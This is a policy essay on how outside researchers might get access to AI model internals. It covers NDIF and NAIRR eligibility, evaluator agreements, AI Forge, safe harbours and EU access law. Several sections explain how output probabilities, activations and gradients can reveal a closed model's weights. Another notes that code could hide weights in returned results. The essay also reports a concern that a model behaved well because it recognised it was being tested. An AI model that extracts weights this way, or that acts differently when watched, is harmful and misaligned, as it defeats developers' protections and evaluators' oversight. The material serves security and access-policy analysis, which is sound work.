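American taxpayers pay for NDIF and for NSF's share of NAIRR, and NDIF appears to have only one node suited to the largest models. In one call for new supercomputers, NSF says it expects at least 90% of each machine to go to researchers through a national, peer-reviewed allocation process. Lawmakers may also be more willing to renew a grant that serves their own universities. A US institution also gives the host someone to contact if a user's code causes trouble, which matters more now that NNsight users write ordinary Python.

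National limits can encourage other governments to pay their share. Germany or Japan could set up a similar service with NDIF's public code. Two hosts would also protect researchers better than one if a grant ended or a machine failed.

Security is a weaker reason for national limits on access to open-weight models, because researchers abroad can download them anyway. It would be a stronger reason for a closed model, whose host would have weights to protect. National limits also deprive the host country of useful research. If a researcher in Kenya finds a fault in Llama and publishes it, American users benefit too.

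Scarce computing time is a better reason to put domestic users first than to exclude everyone else. A host could run foreign researchers' jobs only when no eligible American was waiting, using time that would otherwise be lost. Or it could reserve 5% of the large node's time for them, which is 8.4 hours a week, or about 25 sessions of 20 minutes. NDIF would have to ask NSF whether the grant allows either arrangement.

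## Opening the internals of closed models to outsiders

Even eligible researchers can't use NDIF or NAIRR to study the internals of a closed model. Only the developer can allow that, and developers worry most that people who see enough of a model's internal values could work out its weights.

### Why rich outputs reveal weights

A language model's last step is a multiplication. The model multiplies its final list of activations, h, by a table of weights, W, to get one score for each token:

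z = Wh

The number of entries in h is the model's width, d. In Llama 3.1 405B the width is 16,384 and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so W holds about 2.1 billion weights.

In a tiny model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four words, every list of four scores is a mixture of the two columns of W. If the columns are (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1) and a prompt produces h = (2, 3), the scores are twice the first column plus three times the second, or (2, 3, 5, −1). An outsider sees only the scores, but after two suitable prompts, every new list is a mixture of the first two, which shows that the width is 2.

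The same thing happens at full size. If Z holds the scores from many prompts as its columns, and H holds the matching final activations, then

Z = WH, so rank(Z) ≤ d

The rank is the number of columns that aren't mixtures of the others. It rises as prompts are added, but stops at d. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) treats this limit as well established and looks for similar structure in longer stretches of text.

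Two groups have shown that this is a practical problem for companies. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini and colleagues, 2024) reports successful attacks on commercial models. The researchers worked with the affected companies to put defences in place before publishing. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness, which they describe in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They estimated the width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096 and the cost of the queries at under $1,000.

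Finlayson and colleagues also used the leak to detect certain kinds of model update and to identify which model had produced a full set of outputs. Evaluators complain that providers sometimes change a model without telling them, and this method lets them catch some of those changes. If a company restricts its outputs to hide the model's width, evaluators also lose this check.

The scores also determine most of W itself. What remains uncertain is a matrix A, because for any invertible A

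WH = (WA)(A⁻¹H)

and nothing in the scores can tell W apart from WA. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains why less is uncertain in modern models. They rescale h to a fixed length just before the last step, which leaves only a rotation unknown. An outsider who recovered W would have about 0.5% of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, or 6.5% of the 8B version. The argument doesn't extend to the earlier layers, because they contain nonlinear steps.

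Returning probabilities instead of scores offers little protection, since

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

In the example about France, the logits for "Paris" and "Lyon" differ by about 1, which can be calculated from their probabilities, 0.67 and 0.24. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that a complete set of probabilities contains the model's final activations, up to a linear transformation. So a service that returns all the probabilities already gives access to one set of activations in scrambled form.

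Even the order of the tokens can be revealing. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, full rankings from many prompts approximately reveal the space that W's columns span. The proof uses a classical formula that turns a correlation between rankings, ρₛ, into one between scores:

ρ = 2 sin(πρₛ / 6)

A rank correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.52, so this loses very little. But the proof assumes that the final activations follow a normal distribution, that all tokens' scores vary by the same amount and that the scores are only weakly correlated. Real models may fit these assumptions poorly. A service that ranks only the top few tokens also reveals less.

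Inside the model, a user who can save the values on both sides of a linear step can work out that step's weights. If y = Mx, and the columns of X and Y hold enough independent inputs and their outputs, then

M = YX⁻¹

The last step of each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B turns 14,336 numbers into 4,096. In exact arithmetic, 14,336 independent input-output pairs determine all the weights of that step, and a text of about 11,000 words could supply them. The user would download about 528 MB of activations and could compute the 117 MB of weights from them. Rounding errors would require somewhat more text. Saving only the output of each whole layer is much safer for the developer, because several nonlinear steps separate one layer's output from the next.

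Gradients can reveal weights even faster. For a linear model f(x) = w · x, the gradient with respect to the input is w, so one request reveals the whole model. Learning w from outputs takes as many requests as w has entries. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli and colleagues, 2018) finds that gradients also reduce the requests needed for networks with one hidden layer, by a factor of about the number of inputs. Milli and colleagues left open whether this extends to deeper networks, so it doesn't show how quickly gradients would expose a transformer with a hundred layers.

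### What each kind of result gives away

The table uses Llama 3.1 405B as a stand-in for a closed model and runs from the least revealing results to the most.

| What the host returns | Approximate size | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| A probe's accuracy | A few bytes | Whether a layer holds one piece of information |
| The effect of patching at each of 2,000 places | 8 KB | Which parts of the model matter for one task |
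| One direction from a trained probe | 33 KB | The width, and how a layer represents one idea |
| Every output probability at one position | 0.26 MB | The final activations in scrambled form and, in bulk, most of what defines the last layer |
| One layer's output for 100,000 tokens | 3.3 GB | Examples for training an imitation of the earlier layers |
| Activations on both sides of every linear step | Well over 413 GB for the same text | Nearly all the weights |
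| Gradients in bulk | 810 GB for one full set of weight gradients | Much the same, probably from fewer runs |

The ranking assumes typical amounts of each kind of data, since a single gradient reveals less than a million activations do. It also covers only the data that leaves the server. For example, a researcher could compute gradients throughout the model to estimate 2,000 patching effects and download only those 2,000 estimates.

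Charnock and colleagues rank security risk by depth of access, with white-box access the riskiest. This ranking is right for a user who can save anything, but a white-box experiment that releases only a small result can leak less than a service that offers more limited access but returns every probability.

Many experiments on mechanisms fall in the first three rows. Someone checking Anthropic's claim about a global workspace, for example, could do the analysis on the company's servers and export a few thousand numbers. Exploratory work is harder to accommodate because a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for will want a layer's activations in bulk, and a developer has good reason to hesitate to share those.

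### What the safeguards prevent

Developers can run outsiders' experiments on their own servers, as Shevlane proposed, but their interface is least likely to support new methods. Accepting ordinary Python would solve this, but the developer would have to check for code that hides the model's weights in its results, for instance in the last digits of the numbers that give a probe's direction. Allowing only a fixed list of operations, as NDIF's original graphs did, makes it harder to hide weights but not impossible.

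A cap on the amount of data that leaves the server limits the damage even if the code is malicious. If each project could export 1 MB a day, copying a 405-billion-parameter model would take more than 2,200 years, or about 550 years with the weights compressed to four bits each. Recovering the last layer would take more than a decade. Each day, the researcher could still export 30 probe directions or the results of more than 200,000 patches.

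But under a download cap, one layer's activations for a novel-length text would take nine years to download, and a 17 GB sparse autoencoder would take 47 years. The developer would have to store both and let the researcher work with them on its own servers. Other groups then couldn't examine the autoencoder the way they can examine the public ones for Gemma or Qwen. A cap also can't protect small secrets, such as the model's width, which is one number, or a useful detail of the training recipe, which may fit in a sentence.

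Restricting access to output probabilities makes models harder to evaluate. If a model gives a particular harmful one-token answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000, an evaluator who can only sample will see it once in 10,000 attempts on average, while one who can read the probability needs a single run. Charnock and colleagues say more generally that probabilities reduce the variance of evaluation results, which helps evaluators who have little time. A company could return only the probability of one answer that the evaluator names in advance, which would preserve most of the benefit and leak far less information than the full list.

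Logs record who connected to the servers and what they ran. A company can use them to add up many small downloads and notice when several accounts belong to one group. Logging rarely blocks an experiment, but it can spoil an evaluation, because the company sees the test questions and could train its next model on them. Charnock and colleagues mention separating duties as a safeguard, which here would mean that the people who read the logs don't train the models. If evaluators didn't trust that arrangement, an outside body could hold the logs.

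On-site work gives the company more control. Charnock and colleagues list rooms for reading documents, escorts, personnel checks and a ban on wireless connections from outside devices. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to part of an audit team, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. On-site work would suit a two-week attempt to replicate a finding but not a doctoral thesis, and it shuts out people who can't travel or can't pass the checks. Colleagues elsewhere would also have to trust the people on site.

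Secure hardware could hide the company's weights from the evaluator and the evaluator's test from the company. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that can keep code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the private data. Charnock and colleagues think these tools need to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. Enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, which would be awkward for a week-long training job. They also don't prevent results from revealing weights, so a company would need an output cap as well.

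Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. A non-disclosure agreement discourages this, but it can also stop researchers from publishing, which leaves academics little reason to take part. A contract could reasonably give the company a short review in which to remove specified technical details, but not a general veto over the findings.

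Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods when people move between auditing and the AI industry. A professional auditor could plan for that, but a doctoral student who had to wait a year before joining an AI company would give up a lot for a few weeks of access.

All of these measures take up company staff time. Common standards and a single contact person would reduce the work, as Charnock and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the benefits of wider access may well outweigh the drawbacks, partly because companies already volunteer for assessments that no law requires. That reason is weak, because a company may welcome an assessment that reassures its customers but still refuse one that exposes its design.

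Outsiders could also misuse a model without extracting its weights. Evaluators often ask for a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, and a malicious evaluator could use it to prepare a cyberattack. An output cap wouldn't help much, because harmful instructions can be short. Interpretability researchers could often avoid this problem by working on the public version, which still has its refusals.

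### Who has had access

Charnock and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model. Brundage and colleagues reached much the same view that month and wrote that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products.

The two papers do not independently confirm each other, because Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood worked on both and neither group could see private contracts. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they judged from public information. Brundage and colleagues note that companies usually grant deeper access through individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. A government institute could have examined a closed model's activations without anyone announcing it.

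Charnock and colleagues sort access into three packages, and their evidence gets thinner at each step.

| Package | What the evaluator gets | Evidence that companies have offered it |
|---|---|---|
| Access Level 1 | Black-box access, including versions without safety training, basic information and at least 20 business days | Black-box testing before release appears to be accepted practice, but often for much less time |
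| Access Level 2 | Also fine-tuning, control over sampling, output probabilities and more documentation | Companies have offered individual parts, mostly in 2022 and 2023 |
| Access Level 3 | Also activations, gradients, custom training objectives and detailed records, for more than 20 business days | None found for access to internals |

Charnock and colleagues call the second package the current state of the art and consider it clearly within reach. But their examples of fine-tuning, sampling control and output probabilities come from separate offers, so the examples don't show that any evaluator received the whole package at once. The third package also includes details of how the developer selected its training data. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had disclosed more about its data than the first package requires.

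The next table sets out the best-documented cases, including two agreements that came after both papers.

| Who | What they could examine | Known terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release | About a week | Apollo raised concerns about how to interpret the model's low rates of deception |
| METR, 2025 | The reasoning text of an OpenAI model | OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings didn't contradict its own | A published evaluation |
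| The UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), by 2025 | Versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety filters, with filter scores and design details | Partly described by the companies | Findings that helped the companies strengthen their safeguards |
| METR, October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see | Six staff, with the model architecture excluded | Too early to judge |
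| Goodfire, November 2026 | Internals of OpenAI's models | One of four outside assessors | Too early to judge |

The three older cases produced useful findings without access to activations. The work on filters was the most in-depth, but a filter is separate from the main model, so studying it explains little about how that model reaches its answers.

Access to internals might have helped in the Sonnet 4.5 case. The model rarely deceived its testers, but Apollo was concerned that it may have behaved well because it recognised the test. An evaluator with access to activations could train a probe to detect when the model recognises that it is being tested, then suppress that signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A week would be very little time for that. The suppression might also damage other abilities, so the evaluator would need control experiments.

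None of these cases involves a visiting academic. University researchers who learned something about a closed model's internals, such as Finlayson and colleagues at the University of Southern California, did so from the outputs of an ordinary paid service. Oddly, the public record so far suggests that academics can more easily publish a closed model's width by exploiting a leak than check a safety claim by agreement.

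### Whether embedded evaluators can study internals

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The October and November agreements are a better guide than the pledges to what evaluators will get.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broad, but it is unclear how much access it gives to the model's internals. Reuters reported that the agreement excludes the model architecture, which is hard to reconcile with unrestricted access to activations. The length of a list of activations is the model's width, and a user who can save one list from every layer can count the layers. METR may therefore see only processed results, such as a probe's scores. Or the exclusion may cover only design documents, in which case METR could still learn part of the architecture from its experiments. Anthropic could clarify this by listing the operations METR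 is allowed to run.

OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire includes analysis of model internals, which makes it the clearest public exception to the January finding. Outsiders will learn more about the quality of the access from Goodfire's first report, especially if Goodfire says which layers it could read, whether it could change activations, and whether OpenAI removed any findings.

Neither agreement gives university researchers an obvious way to get access. METR and Goodfire need to know whether a particular model is safe enough, while an interpretability researcher may want to spend a year studying how it stores facts.

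Academics may get access most quickly by joining an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia when an auditing organisation lacks some of the expertise it needs. If Anthropic allowed it, a university group with a new way to detect test awareness could work under METR's agreement instead of negotiating its own contract. The group would still need a written right to publish its method, or the work would benefit only one company.

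### AI Forge

NSF and DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, announced AI Forge on 1 June 2026, working with CAISI. The programme is meant to bring university researchers and AI companies together. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes a forum that combines academic talent with "frontier-scale compute, models, and expertise".

The programme began with three research areas. Interpretability means making a system's behaviour and decisions understandable to people. Control means keeping a system within its operators' intentions and correcting it quickly. Adversarial robustness means that a system keeps working properly under deliberate attack. The programme's guide for researchers, DARPA's *AI Forge*, sets five challenges in each area. The guide draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies.

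DARPA's request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), set out plans for projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, including overheads, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website. A project at that cap would still receive two-thirds of what NDIF's grant provides in an average year.

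DARPA reports nearly 130 university responses to its request. GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions, including Northeastern and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, which provide the staff and machines that run NDIF. Being listed doesn't bring funding. Each university may submit one proposal per round, and a governing council chooses which teams present their ideas and which of those receive awards.

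AI Forge's rules on who can take part are stricter than NDIF's. Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign researchers need approval before their team presents its proposal. A postdoctoral researcher from India at an American university, who could use NDIF with an ordinary university login, may have to submit identity documents to join an AI Forge project. DARPA wants teams to share what they produce, preferably under open-source licences, so people who couldn't join a project could still reuse its tools.

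It isn't clear whether AI Forge will open any closed model. DARPA's guide promises university researchers access to models without defining that access, and NSF's announcement uses the same general language. Two of the challenges seem to call for access to internals. One is to find which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and the other mentions steering activations while a system is running. But a third is to trace the causes of long-running failures "without access to model internals".

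The best evidence of what kind of model access the programme offers comes from GovSignals, which reports that first-round teams were to use cloud services and estimate the computing time or "model credits" they needed. Credits normally buy only black-box access, and a team that rents cloud processors to study an open-weight model doesn't need an AI company's cooperation. Nothing in the programme's published terms so far defines model access as white-box.

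Progress has also been hard to follow. According to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, the first round had closed by late August 2026, when the programme's website showed no active projects. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second round and adds a fourth research area, AI assurance. This area covers checking difficult results and deciding whether to keep trusting a system as conditions change. On 25 November the page still gave 23 October as the date for the next schedule and listed no awards.

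AI Forge already has several things that a scheme for closed models would need, including identity checks, a nonprofit administrator and participating companies. DARPA could add white-box access to a later round by naming the models, the permitted operations and the limits on results before universities write their proposals. Until then, a team that needs a closed model's activations should ask whether it can get them before applying, because it could otherwise receive $1.5 million in funding but only an ordinary account without access to activations.

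## Who should decide on access

A developer that controls access to its closed model may have something to lose from what the research finds, so researchers have proposed ways to limit its control. The developer could commit to published rules, an independent body could choose the researchers, or the law could require access.

### One request under four arrangements

Suppose a doctoral student at the University of São Paulo reads a company's claim that one small group of components lets its closed model recognise when someone is testing it. The student wants gradients to find out whether other components matter as much. The student would use attribution patching to estimate the effect of each of 2,000 places in the model, using 500 pairs of prompts, and would take away only one average per place, about 8 kilobytes in all.

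The computing would cost very little. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and prompts of 200 tokens each, the whole job would use about 15 minutes of H100 time in total, split across the processors that hold the model. Staff time would cost far more, because someone has to check the student's identity and code, set up an account and agree on publication terms.

| Who has the final say | Grounds | Appeal | Who pays |
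|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Whatever it considers relevant | None | The developer, unless it charges the student |
| The developer, under published procedures | Tested risks of this kind of access for this kind of user | Internal review, if the procedures include one | The developer |
| An independent panel | Scientific value, need and security | A second set of reviewers | Public funds for the panel, the developer for staff and machines |
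| A regulator applying the law | Conditions written into the law | Mediation, then the courts | The developer for access, taxpayers for the regulator, the university for security and lawyers |

Nobody has yet set up the last two arrangements for researchers who want a closed model's gradients, so those rows are based on schemes for other confidential data.

### Leaving it to the developer

A developer knows its model's weak points better than outsiders do and suffers most if the weights leak. It can also move quickly, since one manager could approve the student's request in an afternoon and close the account the same day if something looked wrong. METR and Goodfire got their access in autumn 2026 by direct agreement with the companies.

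A student may want access to a company's model to test the company's own claim about it. If a manager there refuses on security grounds, the manager may be right or may be avoiding an embarrassing result. The student can't tell which, because the company doesn't have to justify the refusal.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that applicants to companies' programmes for outside researchers may hear nothing back if they lack connections. It also reports a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into that company's programmes. The paper suggests that the cause may be innocent, with too few staff assigned to a large backlog of applications, but applicants without contacts would still have reason to worry. The evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it shows how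 researchers saw these programmes but not how often connections decided the outcome.

### The proposed safe harbour

Researchers who test models without asking permission risk having their accounts suspended. Longpre and colleagues found that companies' terms of service prohibited much of the testing that would reveal sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, reasons or a chance to appeal. They proposed that developers commit to a safe harbour that protects people who follow agreed rules.

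Under the legal part of the proposal, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test its systems in good faith and follow its policy for reporting flaws. Under the technical part, it would protect their accounts from suspension. The version published by the Knight First Amendment Institute would require researchers to respect users' privacy and avoid harming them or disrupting the business.

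Someone trying to misuse a model could claim to be a researcher. To address this, Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted universities or nonprofits could approve accounts in advance, or the company could review suspensions afterwards through a transparent appeal. Advance approval is safer for the company, but it could exclude independent researchers unless a nonprofit vouches for them.

Longpre and colleagues also asked companies in an open letter to adopt the idea. Their Stanford HAI policy brief, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, reported that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

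American law has not filled the gap. The US Copyright Office acknowledged it but did not create an exemption for AI research, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. Researchers may therefore still face claims under laws against hacking and breaking digital locks. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a voluntary framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). The framework gives companies a common text to adopt, but researchers can't rely on it at companies that haven't adopted it.

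A safe harbour protects people who test a released system with the access they already have, so it wouldn't get the student any gradients. It would help with a weaker version of the experiment, in which the student tries to provoke bad behaviour with some prompts that look like tests and some that don't.

### Making the developer publish its procedures

*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposes that AI companies keep the decision but explain in advance how they will make it. The explanation would go in their safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they will handle models' dangerous abilities. Kembery and Reed found in late 2024 that only Anthropic's framework had begun to address who should get which kind of access. OpenAI's framework mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but didn't define a trusted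 party.

Under a proposed Responsible Access Policy, a company would test what people can do with each kind of access and assess the skills, resources and aims of different users. It would then state when it will grant and withdraw each kind of access. The proposal's example is a grid with four groups of users (governments and safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public) and four kinds of access (a chat window, an interface for sampling, an interface for fine-tuning, and downloadable weights). Each of the 16 cells would show whether the evidence favors granting access, favors denying it, or is too weak to decide.

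The student belongs in the row for the research community, but none of the columns covers gradients. A company could add two columns, one for gradients in bulk and one for small results calculated from gradients on its own servers. The small results reveal far less about the weights, so the company could approve access to them for any researcher with a confirmed university affiliation. The student would then know the likely answer before applying.

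This arrangement needs no new institution, and it gives rejected applicants a written rule to cite. Kembery and Reed suggest keeping the most detailed version inside the company and publishing a shorter one, which would protect trade secrets fairly well. The main burden would be testing sixteen cells for every new model, although a company could reuse results when little had changed.

However, the company still writes and interprets the rules. It could follow its procedure faithfully and still refuse every request for gradients because it judged the evidence too weak. Kembery and Reed acknowledge that a company's incentives may not favour responsible decisions, and they want governments and researchers to audit and contest the policies openly. But they don't propose an outside body that could overturn a decision, so the student could appeal only to the company or to public opinion.

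### A middle course between open and closed models

An independent body could choose which researchers get access without the company having to publish its weights. Bau's 2024 memo on NDIF and NNsight presents this kind of remote access as a middle option between releasing models openly and keeping them closed, which concentrates knowledge in a few companies.

Bau imagines a network of hosts, some with technical protections for closed models and others that are neutral third parties with no product of their own. The memo's reason for neutrality is that businesses that adapt a model don't want to show their data to its developer, which may compete with them. The same reasoning applies to the student, who wouldn't want the company to see the test in advance and prepare a reply. Bau describes the NSF-funded service as an initial neutral host and a pilot for later commercial or regulatory versions.

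Bau says in the memo that a shared network would allow quick safety measures, including automatic updates when someone discovers a new risk. Those updates could cause trouble for researchers who are checking claims about the old version, so the host would have to keep that version available to them.

In March 2025 Bau, Tom McGrath of Goodfire, Sarah Schwettmann of the nonprofit laboratory Transluce and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT took a related proposal to the US government, which was preparing an AI Action Plan. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, they ask for "computational transparency", meaning that outsiders can inspect the calculations a model makes as it runs.

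They make three requests:

- lasting funds for interpretability research, including NDIF
- a working group at NIST, the US standards agency, to write technical standards for transparency and model security
- dedicated computing from NSF and the departments of energy and defence, with simplified access for qualified researchers

Their argument is mostly about competition. They compare closed AI companies to AOL, which controlled many people's access to the internet but lost out to companies that made the open web useful. They also say that researchers studying reasoning models had mostly used China's DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave outsiders no access to the internals of its own reasoning models. The AOL comparison is suggestive at best, since a company can do well for a long time with a closed product. The point about R1 was stronger, although OpenAI weakened it later in 2025 by releasing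 the open-weight gpt-oss models.

With a common standard for experiment files, the student could write the code once for every company, and a reviewer could check it without learning a new system. The submission also claims that NDIF's approach prevents copying. This claim is too strong because large volumes of activations can reveal weights, but the submission does include monitoring and download limits.

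The submission largely leaves open who should decide. It doesn't define a qualified researcher, and none of its three requests would oblige a company to offer a closed model. Its authors also had an interest in the outcome, since Bau directs NDIF and Goodfire sells interpretability work.

### Letting an independent panel choose

A panel can select researchers without running the models. If it only approves people and projects, the code can run on the developer's own servers, under the output limits and other safeguards the developer already uses. Developers would have good reason to object to a neutral host that holds a second copy of their weights, particularly after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

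France does something similar with government records. A committee on statistical confidentiality handles almost 750 requests a year and gives researchers access to 579 administrative sources, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*. Researchers apply to the committee instead of negotiating with each office that produces data. The committee is now considering broader permissions, with continuous checks on how people use the data. Its workload suggests that a permanent body can review many confidential projects. But the records come from public offices, which don't compete with each other and can't withdraw as easily as companies can.

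A panel reviewing the student's request would ask whether the claim matters, whether the test could refute it, and whether an open-weight model would do instead. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that public computing should favour research that companies are likely to neglect, including scrutiny of large models. That priority is sensible and would also suit a panel. A rejected applicant could ask a second group of reviewers to look again. The public would pay for the reviews.

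Panels can have favourites too, because interpretability is a small field and its best-known researchers often have ties to the companies. A panel could exclude members with recent company contracts, publish its acceptance rates and use a light review for requests as small as this one. It should also decide early whether foreigners can apply. If American taxpayers funded the panel and it copied NAIRR's rules, the student would be ineligible however good the project was.

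Participation remains voluntary for companies under this arrangement, so a panel could approve the project in a week and still be unable to give the researchers access if the company that made the claim had never joined.

### What the EU's AI Act allows

A company can refuse access unless it has a legal duty to grant it. The EU's AI Act creates such a duty, but it serves regulators. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's official copy of the text, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check the provider's legal compliance when documents aren't enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU.

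The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August 2026, covers access to weights, source code and the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access can extend to everything the company's own employees have. The Commission may also require the company to turn off logging of what the evaluators do. A provider that doesn't give access can be fined. As written, the rules allow more access than Anthropic or OpenAI is known to have offered METR or Goodfire.

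Academics can take part as outside experts. The Commission can recruit them through an open call, choose them from a standing list or appoint members of the Act's scientific panel. It has to consider an expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, so a researcher who has worked closely with a developer may be harder to appoint. Experts must also protect business secrets. The company can object that an expert lacks the required independence or skills, and the Commission rules on the objection.

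That gives the student very little, because experts investigate the Commission's questions and neither text offers researchers a way to propose their own projects. The scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a serious risk. The European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) also lets the panel ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. If the company had used its claim about test recognition to argue that the model was safe, a panel member might persuade the Commission to check the claim. The student could suggest the experiment but would have no right to run it or see the results.

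The Act's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily, also provides for independent evaluators in some cases. It concerns the most serious risks, and the company normally selects the evaluators, so it doesn't give academics a general right to study model internals either.

### The precedent from online platforms

Researchers have rights of their own under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. The article applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and has two routes. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that one covers data anyone can see on a site and has applied since 2023. The other covers internal data and came fully into effect in October 2025.

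The platform itself assesses each request for public data. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) cites a Commission finding that X accepted only 4.7% of these requests. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. According to the German article *Digital Services Act*, the Commission treated a delay of more than two months as unlawful and rejected attempts to make access depend on payment, institutional affiliation or a location in the EU.

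Researchers have also sued for access. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International free access to public data until the end of June, so that it could study risks before Hungary's elections. The ruling confirmed that researchers can enforce this right themselves and can sue where they are based. The group had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to sue. A student might not know that German judges expect an urgent claim within a month or two, and would need help from a lawyer or an organisation, as Democracy Reporting International had from a civil rights group.

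In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's promise to speed up its process, give researchers free access and let them collect public data automatically. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, doubts that the changes will last and notes that X had not granted direct access to any of the researchers in one public tracker. The law can force a company to change its terms, but in this case doing so took years and a large fine.

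The route for internal data is closer to what the student needs, because a regulator makes the decision. According to the European Commission (2025), applicants must belong to a research institution, show that they can protect the data and promise to publish their results free of charge. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act* adds that they must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. Most company programmes give less detail about the grounds for a decision.

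Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, describes the steps for getting access in Ireland, where most of the large platforms have their EU base. The Irish regulator assesses the application and, if it approves, sends the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes, go to mediation, or challenge the request in court. The regulator can later end access if the researcher stops meeting the conditions. The process gives the company several chances to protect security and trade secrets, but each one can also take time out of a student's doctorate.

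The procedure has produced few results so far. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reported that an official said that month that no researcher had yet obtained access. The procedure was only seven months old then, and those figures are now half a year old. In September, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using this route to investigate Google's AI summaries, but they don't make clear whether it had received data or only applied.

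### Whether the platform rule could reach gradients

ChatGPT will come under the same rule in January 2027. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a related system whose risks OpenAI also has to assess. The Commission will be able to examine the functions behind ChatGPT, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

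If the claim were about an OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, the student could apply to the Irish regulator. Affiliation with a Brazilian university might be enough, since the published conditions require a research institution but not necessarily a European one. The student would have to connect the project to a risk the DSA covers, such as harm to elections or to minors. A study of whether a model gives teenagers harmful advice that tests miss because it recognises them might qualify, but curiosity about how it recognises a test wouldn't.

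Even then, OpenAI could reply that gradients aren't data it holds, since they don't exist until someone requests them. The DSA never defines "data", and platforms tend to take it to mean ready-made, aggregated datasets, according to a summary of *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026). Platforms have to publish catalogues of their internal data so researchers know what to request, but a catalogue is unlikely to include values that nobody has calculated. The student would have a better chance of getting the results of tests OpenAI had already run, since Alliancy reports that the internal route covers results of tests on algorithms. Those results might reveal a weakness in the claim, but the student would be relying on the company's own measurements.

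ChatGPT's designation would not help anyone check a claim about Anthropic's Claude. To cover research on closed models generally, lawmakers would have to name activations, gradients and interventions, and require companies to run approved experiments as well as hand over existing records. They could limit the burden by capping the computing a company must provide for free and letting it charge for larger projects. The two-month limit that the Commission applied to X would be reasonable for a request as small as the student's.
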